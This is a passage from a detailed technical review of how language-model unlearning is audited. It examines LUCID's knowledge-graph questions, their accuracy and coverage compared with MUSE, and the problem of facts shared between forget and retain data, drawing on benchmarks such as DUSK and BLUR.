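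REBEL extracted an average of 1.74 triples from each News passage and 2.11 from each Books passage. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer relationships in narrative text. Dividing the total triple counts by these averages suggests about 14,000 News passages and 19,500 Books passages. Given the size of the two corpora, each passage would be only about 56 tokens, or roughly two sentences. This would give DeepSeek-V3 little context beyond the sentence that states the fact. Facts that become clear only over several pages, such as a character's motives, are unlikely to enter the graph or the questions.

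### How accurate are the facts and questions?

Jiang and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen passages from each corpus by hand and scored them on four measures.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Fact accuracy: does the triple represent the text correctly? | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Question relevance: does the question fit the passage and the triple? | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Question clarity: is the question clear and specific? | 0.99 | 0.99 |
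| Answer consistency: does the reference answer agree with the passage? | 0.91 | 0.84 |

About four in ten of the extracted Books facts are therefore wrong. At the average rates, the sample would contain only about 174 News triples and 211 Books triples. Statistical uncertainty alone means the true accuracy for Books could be between about 0.54 and 0.68. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many people checked the facts or how often they agreed. This omission matters because two careful readers could disagree about whether "religion" is the right relation between Lent and a church.

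If the same error rate applies after removal, about 10,600 of the 27,254 remaining Books triples are wrong, and they produced about 43,600 questions. The true number of wrong triples could be higher, because removal probably takes out correct triples more often than wrong ones. A random extraction error in the forget graph is unlikely to have an exact match in the retain graph.

Most of these questions are still usable, because DeepSeek-V3 works from the passage as well as the triple. Suppose REBEL misreads a scene with Harry Potter and his best friend, Ron Weasley, and extracts (Harry Potter, sibling, Ron Weasley). Given only this triple, a model would generate a question about who Harry's brother is, with "Ron Weasley" as the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3 can use the passage to identify the two as friends and generate a question about their friendship instead. Its prompt includes an instruction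 to keep questions and answers consistent with the text.

The manual check gives a rough estimate of how often a wrong triple still leads to a reference answer that agrees with the passage. For Books, 61% of the triples were right, but 84% of the answers agreed with the passage. Even if every right triple led to an answer that agreed, the other 23 points must have come from wrong triples. Wrong triples make up 39% of the total, so at least 23/39 of them, or about six in ten, led to such an answer. This assumes that right and wrong triples produce the same number of questions per triple on average. The same calculation for News gives 15/24, also about six in ten.

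The passage does not fix every error. At the measured rates, 16% of the Books reference answers (about 17,900 questions) and 9% of the News reference answers (about 6,300) disagree with the text. MUSE has errors of this kind too, such as the question about an opening spell whose reference answer is "Portuguese". A wrong reference answer usually makes unlearning look more successful than it was. A model that remembers the passage perfectly will give the true answer, which doesn't match the reference, and the auditor will conclude that the model has forgotten the passage.

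Correcting the question leaves the error in the graph. In the example above, LUCID's records would still link the question about friendship to a sibling relation that is not in the book, and an auditor who counted that triple as covered would be counting a false fact. A misread triple also cannot match the correct version of the same fact in the retain graph, so the shared fact stays in the audit when it should be removed.

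All four measures leave out the facts that REBEL failed to extract. Fact accuracy measures precision, the share of extracted facts that are right, so a graph with only one triple would score 1.0 if that triple were correct. None of the four measures recall, the share of the facts in the text that the graph contains. *AFCS* (2026) measures both precision and recall for a newer system that extracts facts from Wikipedia.

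*AFCS* reports a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 87.6% on 500 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia is an easier source than a novel, and only about a third of the system's facts came from ordinary prose, so LUCID's users could not expect the same numbers on Books, but they would at least need to know the recall.

*KGGen* (2025) introduces MINE, a test of how much information an extracted graph captures from a text. A language model lists 15 facts from each of 100 articles of about 1,000 words, people verify the facts, and the test counts how many the graph contains. Running the same procedure on a few dozen excerpts from the BBC articles and the novels would give an estimate of how much of each corpus LUCID's graphs leave out.

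### Compared with writing questions straight from passages

A language model can also write questions directly from each passage, without a graph. In *Question-Answer Extraction from Scientific Articles Using Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Azarbonyad, Afzal and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on scientific papers. For the direct approach, they selected the paragraphs most similar to a paper's title, abstract and keywords, and had a language model write questions about them. For the graph approach, they extracted triples with a version of REBEL, kept those prominent in the paper but rare in the wider literature, and had the model write questions from these. Subject experts judged that the graph-based questions covered the papers' main content more fully.

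This gives some support to LUCID's design, but the two projects have different goals. Azarbonyad and colleagues wanted a few questions that would convey a paper's main ideas, and they used their graph to help choose which facts to ask about. LUCID asks about every triple. Azarbonyad and colleagues also found that fine-tuning REBEL on scientific papers was crucial for good triples. Jiang and colleagues mention no comparable training on news or fiction, which may partly explain the low accuracy on Books.

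Jiang and colleagues also do not test LUCID against a similar number of questions generated directly from the passages. They compare it with MUSE's short list of questions, which does not separate the effect of using a graph from the effect of asking hundreds of times as many questions. Five questions for each of the roughly 14,000 News passages would give about 71,000, slightly more than LUCID produced. A developer could generate that many without extracting triples, and the questions would not be limited to REBEL's 220 relations.

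The graph lets the auditor trace each question to a named fact, see which facts have no question, and compare the forget and retain corpora automatically. These capabilities, rather than the size of the audit set, are therefore its distinctive contribution. If the questions were written straight from passages, the auditor would need another way to tell whether two differently worded questions test the same fact.

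Another option is to use an existing graph. *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?* takes its triples from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge. This avoids extraction errors in the auditor's pipeline, but it does not help a publisher whose articles contain facts missing from both databases.

### Limits of the pipeline

Jiang and colleagues applied the system only to MUSE and used only DeepSeek-V3 to write questions, which they name as the two main limitations in their preprint. The accuracy figures therefore come from British news and a single series of novels, and error rates might be very different for medical records or legal contracts. Any tendency in DeepSeek-V3's output, such as asking about added details, could also affect all 181,464 questions. The researchers released their code and the audit sets so that others could extend the work.

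The conference paper leaves auditing the retain graph to future work. LUCID builds this graph but uses it only as a filter, so none of its questions test the knowledge the model should have kept. LUCID alone therefore cannot distinguish forgetting from a general loss of ability, and an auditor currently has to pair it with a separate test of retained knowledge, such as MUSE's retain questions. Extending LUCID to test this knowledge too should be fairly simple, since the retain graph already exists and DeepSeek-V3 could write questions from its triples with the same prompt.

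## How much of the forget corpus do the questions cover?

Coverage is the share of facts in the forget corpus that an audit's questions test. An audit cannot detect knowledge of the untested facts, so low coverage makes a good result weaker evidence of unlearning. Jiang and colleagues used LUCID's knowledge graphs to estimate coverage for MUSE. They counted a triple as covered when both of its entities matched entities in MUSE's questions, regardless of the relation between them.

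| | Facts in the graph | Covered facts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, all facts | 24,763 | 193 | 0.78% |
| News, shared facts removed | 16,912 | 102 | 0.60% |
| Books, all facts | 41,123 | 2,922 | 7.11% |
| Books, shared facts removed | 27,254 | 473 | 1.74% |

By this measure, MUSE leaves more than 99% of the News facts and about 93% of the Books facts untested. Excluding facts that also appear in the retain graph lowers coverage further. For Books, this removes a third of all facts but 84% of the covered ones, probably because the main characters' names appear throughout the novels, the fan encyclopedia and the questions.

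### What entity matching gets wrong

The Books figure is almost certainly too high. It implies that each question covers more than 20 facts on average, but a MUSE question has one short answer, so it normally tests one fact. Jiang and colleagues put MUSE's News audit at 100 questions, and *Leak@k* (2025), a study of what unlearned models reveal under random sampling, uses the same number. If Books also has 100 questions, the average is 29 facts per question. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), a paper on unlearning without a retain set, reports 220 forget questions across MUSE, which would leave 120 for Books, or 24 facts per question.

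A question that asks where Harry Potter first meets Ron Weasley names both boys, so every triple that joins them counts as covered, including their friendship and any false relation that REBEL extracted. A model could name the right place without knowing any of those facts. The published definition leaves open whether the matching pools entities across questions. If it does, the overcount would be larger, because one question about Harry and another about Hogwarts would cover every triple that links the two. With pooling, fifty names spread over the questions would form 1,225 pairs.

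Jiang and colleagues conclude that true coverage is probably lower than they report, because a question can match both entities in a triple without testing the relation between them. But entity matching can also miss facts that a question does test. Lord Voldemort is also called Tom Riddle and You-Know-Who in the novels, and a triple that uses one name will not match a question that uses another. Similarly, MUSE's question about what Aunt Petunia tells "her son" doesn't name Dudley.

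Good questions may cause a larger undercount, because they leave out the entity they ask for. In MUSE's question about the moderator of the Twitter event with Ron DeSantis, the name David Sacks appears only in the reference answer. If the matching ignores reference answers, the question is not counted as covering the fact that Sacks was the moderator, even though it tests that fact.

An upper limit on coverage avoids these problems. If each of 100 questions tests one fact, coverage is at most 0.40% for News and 0.24% for Books. Entity matching made Books look nine times better covered than News, but the limit for Books is slightly lower. Both percentages still depend on LUCID's fact counts, which include wrong triples and leave out an unknown number of true ones. The conclusion that coverage is low doesn't depend on the exact counts, because 100 such questions could cover 10% of the News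 corpus only if its 0.8 million tokens contained no more than 1,000 facts.

Coverage also depends on whether we count excerpts or facts. Lee and colleagues drew their questions from random excerpts, of which the News forget set has about 390. A hundred random draws would land on about 88 different excerpts. An auditor could therefore report that the same MUSE questions cover 23% of the excerpts or 0.4% of the facts. The figures differ because the average excerpt contributes about 63 facts to LUCID's graph.

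*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a stricter matching method to compare automatically generated forget sets with the 400 original question-and-answer pairs for 20 TOFU authors. For each original pair, a program retrieves the three most similar candidates about the same author, and GPT-4o judges whether any of them makes the same factual claim. Both the attribute and its value must agree, so two pairs about an author's birthplace match only if they give the same place. The method can undercount matches because a single candidate must contain the whole fact.

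An auditor could use the same procedure to measure coverage by matching claims instead of names. The auditor would turn each triple into a statement and look for a MUSE question that tests it. For the News graph, the second model would have to make about 25,000 judgements, which is fewer than the number of questions in LUCID's own News audit.

### Memorisation cases on News

Jiang and colleagues ran both audits on the same models and counted memorisation cases, once by a ROUGE recall of 1 and once by entailment. The percentages in brackets give the change from the original model.

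| Model | MUSE, ROUGE | LUCID, ROUGE | MUSE, entailment | LUCID, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | 4,688 | 19 | 23,605 |
| GA with KLR | 18 (−45%) | 3,702 (−21%) | 3 (−84%) | 21,650 (−8%) |
| NPO with KLR | 19 (−42%) | 3,780 (−19%) | 6 (−68%) | 21,571 (−9%) |
| NPO with GDR | 27 (−18%) | 4,454 (−5%) | 13 (−32%) | 23,474 (−1%) |
| Task vector | 33 (0%) | 4,853 (+4%) | 10 (−47%) | 23,808 (+1%) |

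LUCID detects far more memorisation cases than MUSE, mostly because it has about 696 times as many questions (69,609 against 100). Before unlearning, the number of cases measured by ROUGE rises from 33 with MUSE to 4,688 with LUCID, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a 142-fold increase in detection power. But the share of questions that reveal a case falls from 33% to 6.7%. Measured by entailment, the count rises 1,242-fold and the share rises from 19% to 34%.

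Even the shares are not directly comparable. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o copy each reference answer from the article in as few words as possible. This makes it easier for a model to reproduce every word of the answer. Jiang and colleagues list no such requirement for LUCID's answers. LUCID also excludes facts that appear in its retain graph, while MUSE does not.

Some cases also represent the same fact. LUCID can include up to five questions about each triple, so the 4,688 ROUGE cases may come from as few as 938 facts. The 23,605 entailment cases must involve at least 4,721 of the 16,912 facts, assuming each question tests its source triple.

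The changes after unlearning are more informative, because they compare models on the same questions. Gradient ascent with KLR appears to remove almost half of the ROUGE cases and five-sixths of the entailment cases on MUSE's questions. On LUCID's questions, it removes about a fifth of the ROUGE cases and a twelfth of the entailment cases. A developer who saw only the MUSE results would think the method works much better than the LUCID results suggest.

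Chance could explain part of the difference in ROUGE. If the 33 and 18 cases came from two independent samples of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 10% to 67%, which includes LUCID's 21%. The real interval is probably narrower because the two models answered the same questions. The same calculation for entailment gives 48% to 95%, far above LUCID's 8%, so the two audit sets must differ in what they ask or in how well the entailment model can score their answers.

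The small audit does better at ranking the methods. Under ROUGE, the methods rank in the same order in both audits: GA with KLR first, then NPO with KLR, NPO with GDR and the task vector. Under entailment, the two KLR methods rank above the other two in both audits, but the order within each pair changes. The 100 questions were therefore enough to identify the two strongest methods, but not to estimate well how much knowledge those methods removed.

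LUCID's large counts of memorisation cases are hard to interpret because the published tables have no row for the retrained reference. The reference still gets an average score of 33.1 on MUSE's News questions, so it would presumably produce some memorisation cases on LUCID's questions too.

GA with KLR removed 1,955 of LUCID's 23,605 entailment cases. If the retrained reference produced 20,000 cases, exact unlearning would remove 3,605, and GA with KLR would have achieved 54% of that reduction. If the reference produced 5,000, GA with KLR would have achieved about 11%. Both reference counts are hypothetical, but either is compatible with the published table. Running the retrained model on LUCID's questions would give the actual count.

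### When is a small sample enough?

Jiang and colleagues defend counting cases by analogy with software testing. They argue that each case is a specific failure for which a model's provider might be liable, so a list of 4,688 is more useful to the provider than a list of 33, even if the failure rate is lower. This is a reasonable argument for an auditor who wants to find individual leaks, but estimating how much a model remembers on average takes far fewer questions.

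For a random sample of $n$ facts with one question each, the 95% margin of error on a failure rate $p$ is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the model reveals 34% of the facts, an estimate of this rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000. The number of facts in the corpus hardly affects this margin when the sample is a small part of the corpus. Low coverage therefore doesn't make an average from a properly drawn sample unreliable.

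Low coverage seriously weakens the claim that a model retains nothing from the forget corpus. Suppose an auditor asks 100 random questions and finds no memorisation cases. If the model still reveals a share $p$ of the facts, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 3%. At 95% confidence, the auditor therefore cannot rule out that the model still reveals about 500 of the 16,912 facts in the reduced News graph.

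If the model reveals only one fact, the leak is harder to find, because the chance that a random sample includes that fact equals the sample's coverage. For a sample of 100 of the 16,912 facts, the chance is 0.6%. For a 95% chance of finding the leak, the auditor would have to test 95% of the facts, or about 16,070. Even this assumes that one question is always enough to reveal a remembered fact.

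How much coverage an audit needs depends on its purpose. A researcher comparing two unlearning methods can use a few hundred random questions. A hospital that wants to know whether a model still reveals any patient's diagnosis needs to test nearly every diagnosis, because even one leak would harm someone, even if the average leak rate is low.

Benchmark questions are not a random sample of facts, even when chosen partly by chance. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o choose which fact to ask about in each random excerpt. Their instructions favoured facts with a single answer, a few words long, that could not be guessed from common knowledge alone. One question asks what percentage of Israel's arms imports came from the United States between 2019 and 2023 (the answer is "69%"). An explanation of why the imports rose would hardly ever fit these instructions. The formula above does not measure coverage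 of such facts, because they had almost no chance of being selected.

An auditor could draw 1,000 triples at random from LUCID's list, write one checked question about each, and get a defensible average for the facts in the graph without using all 69,609 of LUCID's questions. Drawing 1,000 questions directly from LUCID's audit set would be slightly worse, because several could be about the same triple. Neither sample would represent the facts that REBEL failed to extract.

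Another way to reach high coverage is to have the model forget less. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) criticizes RWKU for requiring the removal of everything about a person, which a small set of questions cannot test effectively. Its own dataset, Less Prominent Facts, has 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions on five obscure historical topics. The model only has to forget those 100 facts, so the audit can test all of them. The same approach would work for a person who submits a list of private details, but not for a publisher who wants the contents of a whole archive removed.

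An audit report should also make clear which facts went untested. Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, propose two measures for the routes by which a system could reveal information, such as a model's answers or a stored document:

$$\text{Cov}_{\text{test}} = \frac{\sum_p w_p z_p}{\sum_p w_p}, \qquad \text{Cov}_{\text{pass}} = \frac{\sum_p w_p z_p b_p}{\sum_p w_p}.$$

Here $w_p$ is the weight of route $p$, $z_p$ is 1 if the auditor has completed the route's tests and 0 otherwise, and $b_p$ is 1 if the route passed. Treating each News fact as a route of equal weight puts MUSE's result roughly in this form. After GA with KLR, 82 of the 100 questions produced no ROUGE case, a pass rate of 82% among the questions asked. If each question tests one fact, test coverage is 0.40% of the 24,763 facts and pass coverage is 0.33%.

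Unequal weights would let an auditor count a home address more heavily than a job title. Xu and colleagues warn that dividing the routes differently can change these ratios even when the system stays the same, so two audits are comparable only if they use the same divisions and weights. Knowledge graphs have the same problem, because one extraction model may split a sentence into two triples where another produces four.

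### Questions the forget corpus does not answer

An audit set can also contain questions whose answers are not in the forget corpus. This can happen in WMDP, where the questions and the forget corpora are separate. Hu and colleagues tested how closely the two match by checking whether any word of at least seven characters in each correct answer, excluding very common words, appeared in the forget corpus. They did the same for the questions.

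| | Questions | Question shares a keyword with the corpus | Correct answer shares a keyword with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 100.0% | 92.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 99.9% | 46.1% |

The question column means little because ordinary technical words appear in almost any large collection on the subject. The answer column is more useful, but it also counts accidental matches. Hu and colleagues inspected the first five cybersecurity questions with a matching answer and found that the corpus contained something relevant to only one, a question about a command in a security-testing tool. The corpus showed the same command with a different setting.

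The other four matches were coincidences. One correct answer was that a password contained a special character, and "special" matched "specially" in a document about graphics memory on Android phones. Another question required working out the output of a short program. The answer contained "checksum", which appears in the corpus only in an unrelated error message.

From this one genuine match in five, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Multiplying one-fifth by 46.1% gives 9%, slightly below their range. A sample of five is also far too small for a reliable estimate. Even if the five had been chosen at random, the 95% interval for the share of genuine matches would run from about 0.5% to 72%, which is equivalent to a range from well under 1% to 33% of all the cybersecurity questions.

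Hu and colleagues treat 46.1% as an upper limit on the share of questions whose answers could be learned from the corpus, but keyword matching can also undercount. The corpus might give an answer in different words, and an answer made up of short words or numbers cannot match. The biology figure is uncertain for the same reasons, and Hu and colleagues did not inspect any of its matches. A close fit between corpus and questions is more plausible in biology, though, because the corpus there consists of papers that the experts used to write the questions.

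The mismatch affects how to read the cybersecurity scores. Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, lowers the probability of the least predictable words in the forget documents, which tend to carry the specific information. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 18 points for the early version of RMU. Hu and colleagues suggest that RMU achieves larger reductions by damaging the model's handling of the whole subject, including questions whose answers aren't in the corpus.

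Their explanation is plausible, and it fits RMU's large losses on MMLU's computer security questions. It is also convenient for them, because it attributes their method's weak result to a problem with the benchmark. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the cybersecurity corpus and see which WMDP questions it newly answers correctly. Those questions would be good candidates for auditing whether unlearning removed the influence of those documents.

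The remaining questions would still matter to a developer who wants to remove the hazardous knowledge whatever its source. In that case, the questions may be appropriate but the forget corpus too narrow, and the developer would need to add documents containing the missing knowledge before unlearning.

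## What should be done with facts that appear in both the forget and the retain data?

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions about BBC articles in MUSE's News corpus. The first is who became the new director general of the CBI, a British employers' organisation. The model answered "Rain Newton-Smith" before unlearning and named her predecessor, Tony Danker, afterwards. The second is when the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland, and the model gave the correct year, 1472, both times.

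An auditor who scored both as forget questions would record one success and one failure, but the correct answer to the Orkney question, "1472", doesn't show that unlearning failed. Many accounts of Scottish history give that year, so Llama-2 may have learned it in pretraining, or another BBC article in the retain set may mention it. In either case, a model retrained without the forget set could also answer "1472". The CBI question is a better test because a model is unlikely to know about a recent appointment unless it has trained on recent news. It would be just as uninformative as the Orkney question if a retain article reported the same appointment.

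LUCID handles such cases by dropping a forget fact when the retain graph contains an identical triple.

### How shared facts changed the News results

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues tested four unlearned models on two versions of the News audit. The full version has 126,224 questions, and the version without shared facts has 69,609.

| Method | ROUGE cases, full audit | ROUGE cases, shared facts removed | Change | Entailment cases, full audit | Entailment cases, shared facts removed | Change |
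|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with KLR | 13,298 | 3,702 | −72.2% | 52,309 | 21,650 | −58.6% |
| NPO with KLR | 13,315 | 3,780 | −71.6% | 52,072 | 21,571 | −58.6% |
| NPO with GDR | 15,499 | 4,454 | −71.3% | 56,347 | 23,474 | −58.3% |
| Task vector | 18,166 | 4,853 | −73.3% | 58,389 | 23,808 | −59.2% |

Some of this fall is automatic, because the smaller audit has 45% fewer questions. The rest comes from a difference between the questions. For the task vector model, the share of removed questions that produced a ROUGE case was

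$$\frac{18{,}166 - 4{,}853}{126{,}224 - 69{,}609} = \frac{13{,}313}{56{,}615} \approx 23.5\%,$$

compared with 4,853/69,609, or 7.0%, for the questions that stayed. Under entailment, the shares were 61% and 34%. The other three models show the same pattern, with ROUGE shares of 17% to 20% on the removed questions and 5% to 6% on the rest.

Repetition probably explains much of the gap, since a fact in both corpora appears at least twice in the training data. Shared facts also tend to be widely known, so the model may have learned many of them before fine-tuning. Training on retain text during unlearning cannot be the main reason, because the task vector method uses no retain text and its model has the highest share.

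The full audit also gives shared facts extra weight. The 7,851 removed facts have an average of 7.2 questions each, compared with 4.1 for the others, even though LUCID's prompt allows at most five questions per triple. LUCID most likely generated a new set of questions for each passage in which a shared fact occurred, but Jiang and colleagues do not discuss this. Counting facts instead of questions would probably show a smaller effect.

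The same numbers roughly show whether the unlearning methods spared the shared facts. Jiang and colleagues do not report the original model's results on the full audit, but the task vector model can stand in for it, since its counts on the smaller audit are within 4% of the original model's. GA with KLR produced 28% fewer ROUGE cases than the task vector model on the removed questions and 24% fewer on the rest. Under entailment, the reductions were 11% and 9%. GA with KLR therefore seems to have weakened the model's recall of shared facts at least as much as its recall of facts found only in the forget articles.

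### Two misleading statements about the results

The conference paper's abstract describes shared knowledge as "inflating ROUGE from 19.7% to 26.1%". These figures are the smallest and largest relative increases among the four models, not a rise in the ROUGE score itself from 19.7% to 26.1%. For the task vector model, the average ROUGE score is about 0.28 on the full audit and 0.22 without shared facts, a relative difference that Jiang and colleagues give as 26.1%.

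The abstract's entailment range, 32.4% to 35.2%, can be checked against the case counts. The task vector model's entailment score is 46.3% (58,389/126,224) on the full audit and 34.2% (23,808/69,609) on the smaller one. The full-audit score is 35.2% higher in relative terms and 12 percentage points higher in absolute terms.

Shared facts also make unlearning look less successful than it was, because a high score on forget questions means that the model still gives the answers. Jiang and colleagues make this point when they describe the extra cases as false positives. Yet in the same passage they conclude that evaluations with shared facts may "significantly overestimate unlearning effectiveness". The abstract of their 2025 preprint is clearer, because it refers to inflated "memorization measurements".

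Shared facts could still lead to an overestimate if the auditor reports only the relative reduction in cases. Again relative to the task vector model, GA with KLR appears to remove 26.8% of ROUGE cases on the full audit and 23.7% on the smaller one. That three-point difference is much smaller than the effect on the scores.

Jiang and colleagues also infer that a substantial part of MUSE's questions test knowledge the model should keep, because removing shared facts cuts the number of News facts those questions cover from 193 to 102. This evidence is weak, because entity matching does not show how many questions ask about a shared fact. Finding that number would require comparing MUSE's 100 questions directly with the retain articles, which would take a few hours.

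### What exact matching misses

Two articles can state the same fact but produce different triples. For example, a forget article might produce (Rain Newton-Smith, employer, CBI), while a retain article produces (Confederation of British Industry, director, Rain Newton-Smith). A reader of either article would know where Newton-Smith works, but the triples use different relations, put the entities in a different order and name the organisation differently. LUCID would therefore keep the forget triple and count a correct answer about her employer as a memorisation case.

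Extraction errors cause further misses, because REBEL has to extract the fact from both corpora in the same form. It found 54% of the expected facts in the earlier test, and at that rate two independent attempts would both find a given fact only about 29% of the time. The rate on MUSE could be higher, because a widely reported fact gives REBEL several chances in each corpus. The misread triples described earlier add to the problem.

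Even perfect matching would miss facts that the model learned before fine-tuning, since it compares only the forget and retain data. If the year 1472 appears in a forget article but in no retain article, LUCID keeps the Orkney question. The retrained reference could still answer it, because it started from the same Llama-2 model.

Exact matching can also remove too much, because LUCID's questions often cover details outside the triple. For example, both corpora might contain a triple that places a hospital in Gaza, while only the forget article states how many patients the hospital had on a particular day. When LUCID drops the triple, it also drops any question about the number of patients. Some of the 56,615 removed questions may have tested facts unique to the forget articles, and some of the supposed false positives may have been real failures.

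Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on relation extraction to support their claim that their approach captures most of the overlap, but they do not report measuring this on MUSE. An auditor could check the claim by taking 200 facts that LUCID kept and searching the retain corpus for each one by meaning. The auditor would also need to read a sample of the removed questions and check whether the retain corpus answers them.

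MUSE allows a more direct remedy because it already has a retrained reference model. The auditor can put every question to that model and set aside those it answers correctly. This would catch paraphrased facts, extraction failures and knowledge from the original training, and would require generating 69,609 short answers with a fairly small model. Matching is still needed, because a model often fails to recall a fact that its training text contains, so a wrong answer from the reference doesn't prove that the retain corpus lacks the fact. The reference will also guess some answers correctly.

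These difficulties are not limited to LUCID. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues say that a credible test suite has to check whether the model knew the target facts before unlearning and whether the forget and retain sets overlap. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* argues that the retain set determines what a model should forget, and that current datasets do not mark this boundary in detail. The paper introduces SUITE, an evaluation protocol and training corpus that represents the boundary for real-world facts.

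### DUSK: documents with known overlap

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to write the documents so that the overlap is known in advance. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) did this in DUSK, a benchmark built from the profiles of 120 invented professors. GPT-4 generated 20 question-and-answer pairs about each professor, covering details such as nationality, department, awards and office number. As with TOFU's fictional author profiles, the first profiles were too uniform, and nearly 40% of the graduation years were 2010. Jeung and colleagues revised the prompts over four rounds to make the profiles more varied.

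They then turned the profiles into five documents in different styles, including an interview, a feature story and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents. The other 60 are divided among the documents, 12 to each. One document is the forget set and the other four are the retain set. Unlearning should remove the facts about the 12 professors found only in the forget document and keep the facts about the 60 shared ones. It should also remove the forget document's wording, even where it describes a shared professor.

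Jeung and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B, whose training data could not have included any of the professors. They fine-tuned one copy on all five documents and another on only the retain documents. They then tested nine versions of five unlearning methods, with separate questions about forget-only, shared and retain-only facts. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for six of these versions and each one's average score on six general tests such as MMLU. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised passages and then subtracts a task vector.

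| Model | Forget-only facts | Shared facts | Retain-only facts | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| GA | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| GA with KLR | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

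The retrained reference loses almost all the forget-only facts and keeps almost all the shared ones, so it is possible to do both. None of the nine versions came close to this result. GA closed about three-quarters of the gap between the original model and the reference on forget-only facts, but it also cut the score on shared facts almost in half. TAU scored nearly the same on shared facts as on forget-only facts. RMU kept more of the shared knowledge, mostly because it forgot less overall.

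Before unlearning, the model already knew the shared facts better than the forget-only ones (98.6 against 83.8), which supports repetition as an explanation for the high success rate on LUCID's removed questions. But repetition did not protect the shared facts during unlearning. Relative to the retrained reference, all nine versions lost at least as much on shared facts as on retain-only facts. An auditor who checked only MMLU and similar general benchmarks would miss most of this damage. GA, for example, lost 48 points on shared facts but only about 3 on the general tests.

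The ranking of the methods is less reliable than the overall result. Jeung and colleagues tried to equalise the damage by stopping each method after the first pass through the data that brought its retain-only score below 70. A single pass can take the score far below 70, and the final scores range from 50.7 to 69.6. NPO's high score on shared facts may therefore be due as much to an earlier stop as to a better method.

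Shared facts also complicate membership inference, the test for traces of training. Even a perfectly unlearned model should show somewhat more familiarity with the forget document than with unseen text, because about 60 of the 72 professors also appear in the retain data. Jeung and colleagues therefore compare the model's test result with that of the retrained reference, instead of expecting no difference between the two texts. Otherwise, an auditor could penalise a model that had unlearned correctly.

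DUSK simplifies the overlap in real documents. A professor's whole profile is either shared or unique, so a method could succeed by learning which 12 people to forget. News articles often share some facts about a person but not others. It can also be hard to tell which facts are shared. Jeung and colleagues' motivating example pairs a newspaper report of a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Tokyo with an encyclopedia sentence about a strong tremor in the Japanese capital. They describe the magnitude as common to both texts, but the figure 6.2 appears only in the newspaper report. Each shared fact in DUSK also has four retained copies, while a fact in a real corpus may have only one. Methods that fail on DUSK would probably do even worse on news articles.

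### BLUR: forget and retain content in one query

Overlap can also occur within a single question. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer who removes knowledge of biological weapons from a model, and a user who then asks it whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medical form of botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon, so the question belongs to neither the forget set nor the retain set.

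Their benchmark, BLUR, approximates such cases by joining a forget question to an unrelated retain question. One query asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. The benchmark has 400 combined queries for TOFU, 200 for Harry Potter and 1,702 for RWKU, plus a set based on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. Hu and colleagues wrote new retain questions for RWKU because they considered its own neighbour questions too closely related to the people the model had to forget.

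They tested GA, NPO and a third method, SCRUB, and also ran GA and NPO with a KL retain term. For each retain question, they calculated the ROUGE-L recall of the unlearned model's answer, with the original model's answer as the reference. With GA, this score fell when they added a forget question to the query:

| | Retain question alone | Combined query |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
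| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| RWKU | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Across all five versions, the score on combined queries was lower by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 for Harry Potter, 3.2 to 6.1 for WMDP and 2.7 to 3.6 for RWKU. In one WMDP example, a model still gave a garbled but recognisable answer about Euler's theorem. When the query also contained a question about cloning part of a norovirus, its answer no longer explained the theorem.

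The size of the effect is uncertain because Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's recall on combined queries. Even an undamaged model may phrase an answer differently when asked two questions at once, as the original model did with the theorem in the Euler example. Any length limit would also leave less room for the second answer. A simple control would compare the original model's combined answer with its answer to the retain question alone.

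Hu and colleagues do provide this control for perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the original model. On WMDP, adding a forget question raised the perplexity of the original model's answers from 1.4 to 2.1 and that of the GA model's answers from 108 to 574. This supports the claim of extra damage, but on RWKU perplexity fell for three of the five unlearned versions, so the evidence from this measure is mixed.

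BLUR also includes multiple-choice questions with forget-related terms among the wrong options. For example, one abstract algebra question offers "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, as an answer. Including these terms lowered the MMLU accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU from 61.0% to 49.7%, while GA's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that methods like GA make the forget terms less probable, which makes those wrong options easier to reject. RMU disrupts the model's activations on forget text, and a single term may be enough to trigger this.

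Combined queries test whether a model can still use knowledge it should have kept when the same query includes forbidden material. They do not test shared facts directly, since each half has its own answer and the halves are usually unrelated. Questions like the one about Botox are closer to testing shared facts. Hu and colleagues leave more intricate mixtures for future work. They also supply text for retraining unlearned models to see whether the knowledge returns, which is a different kind of test.

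### Should shared facts stay?

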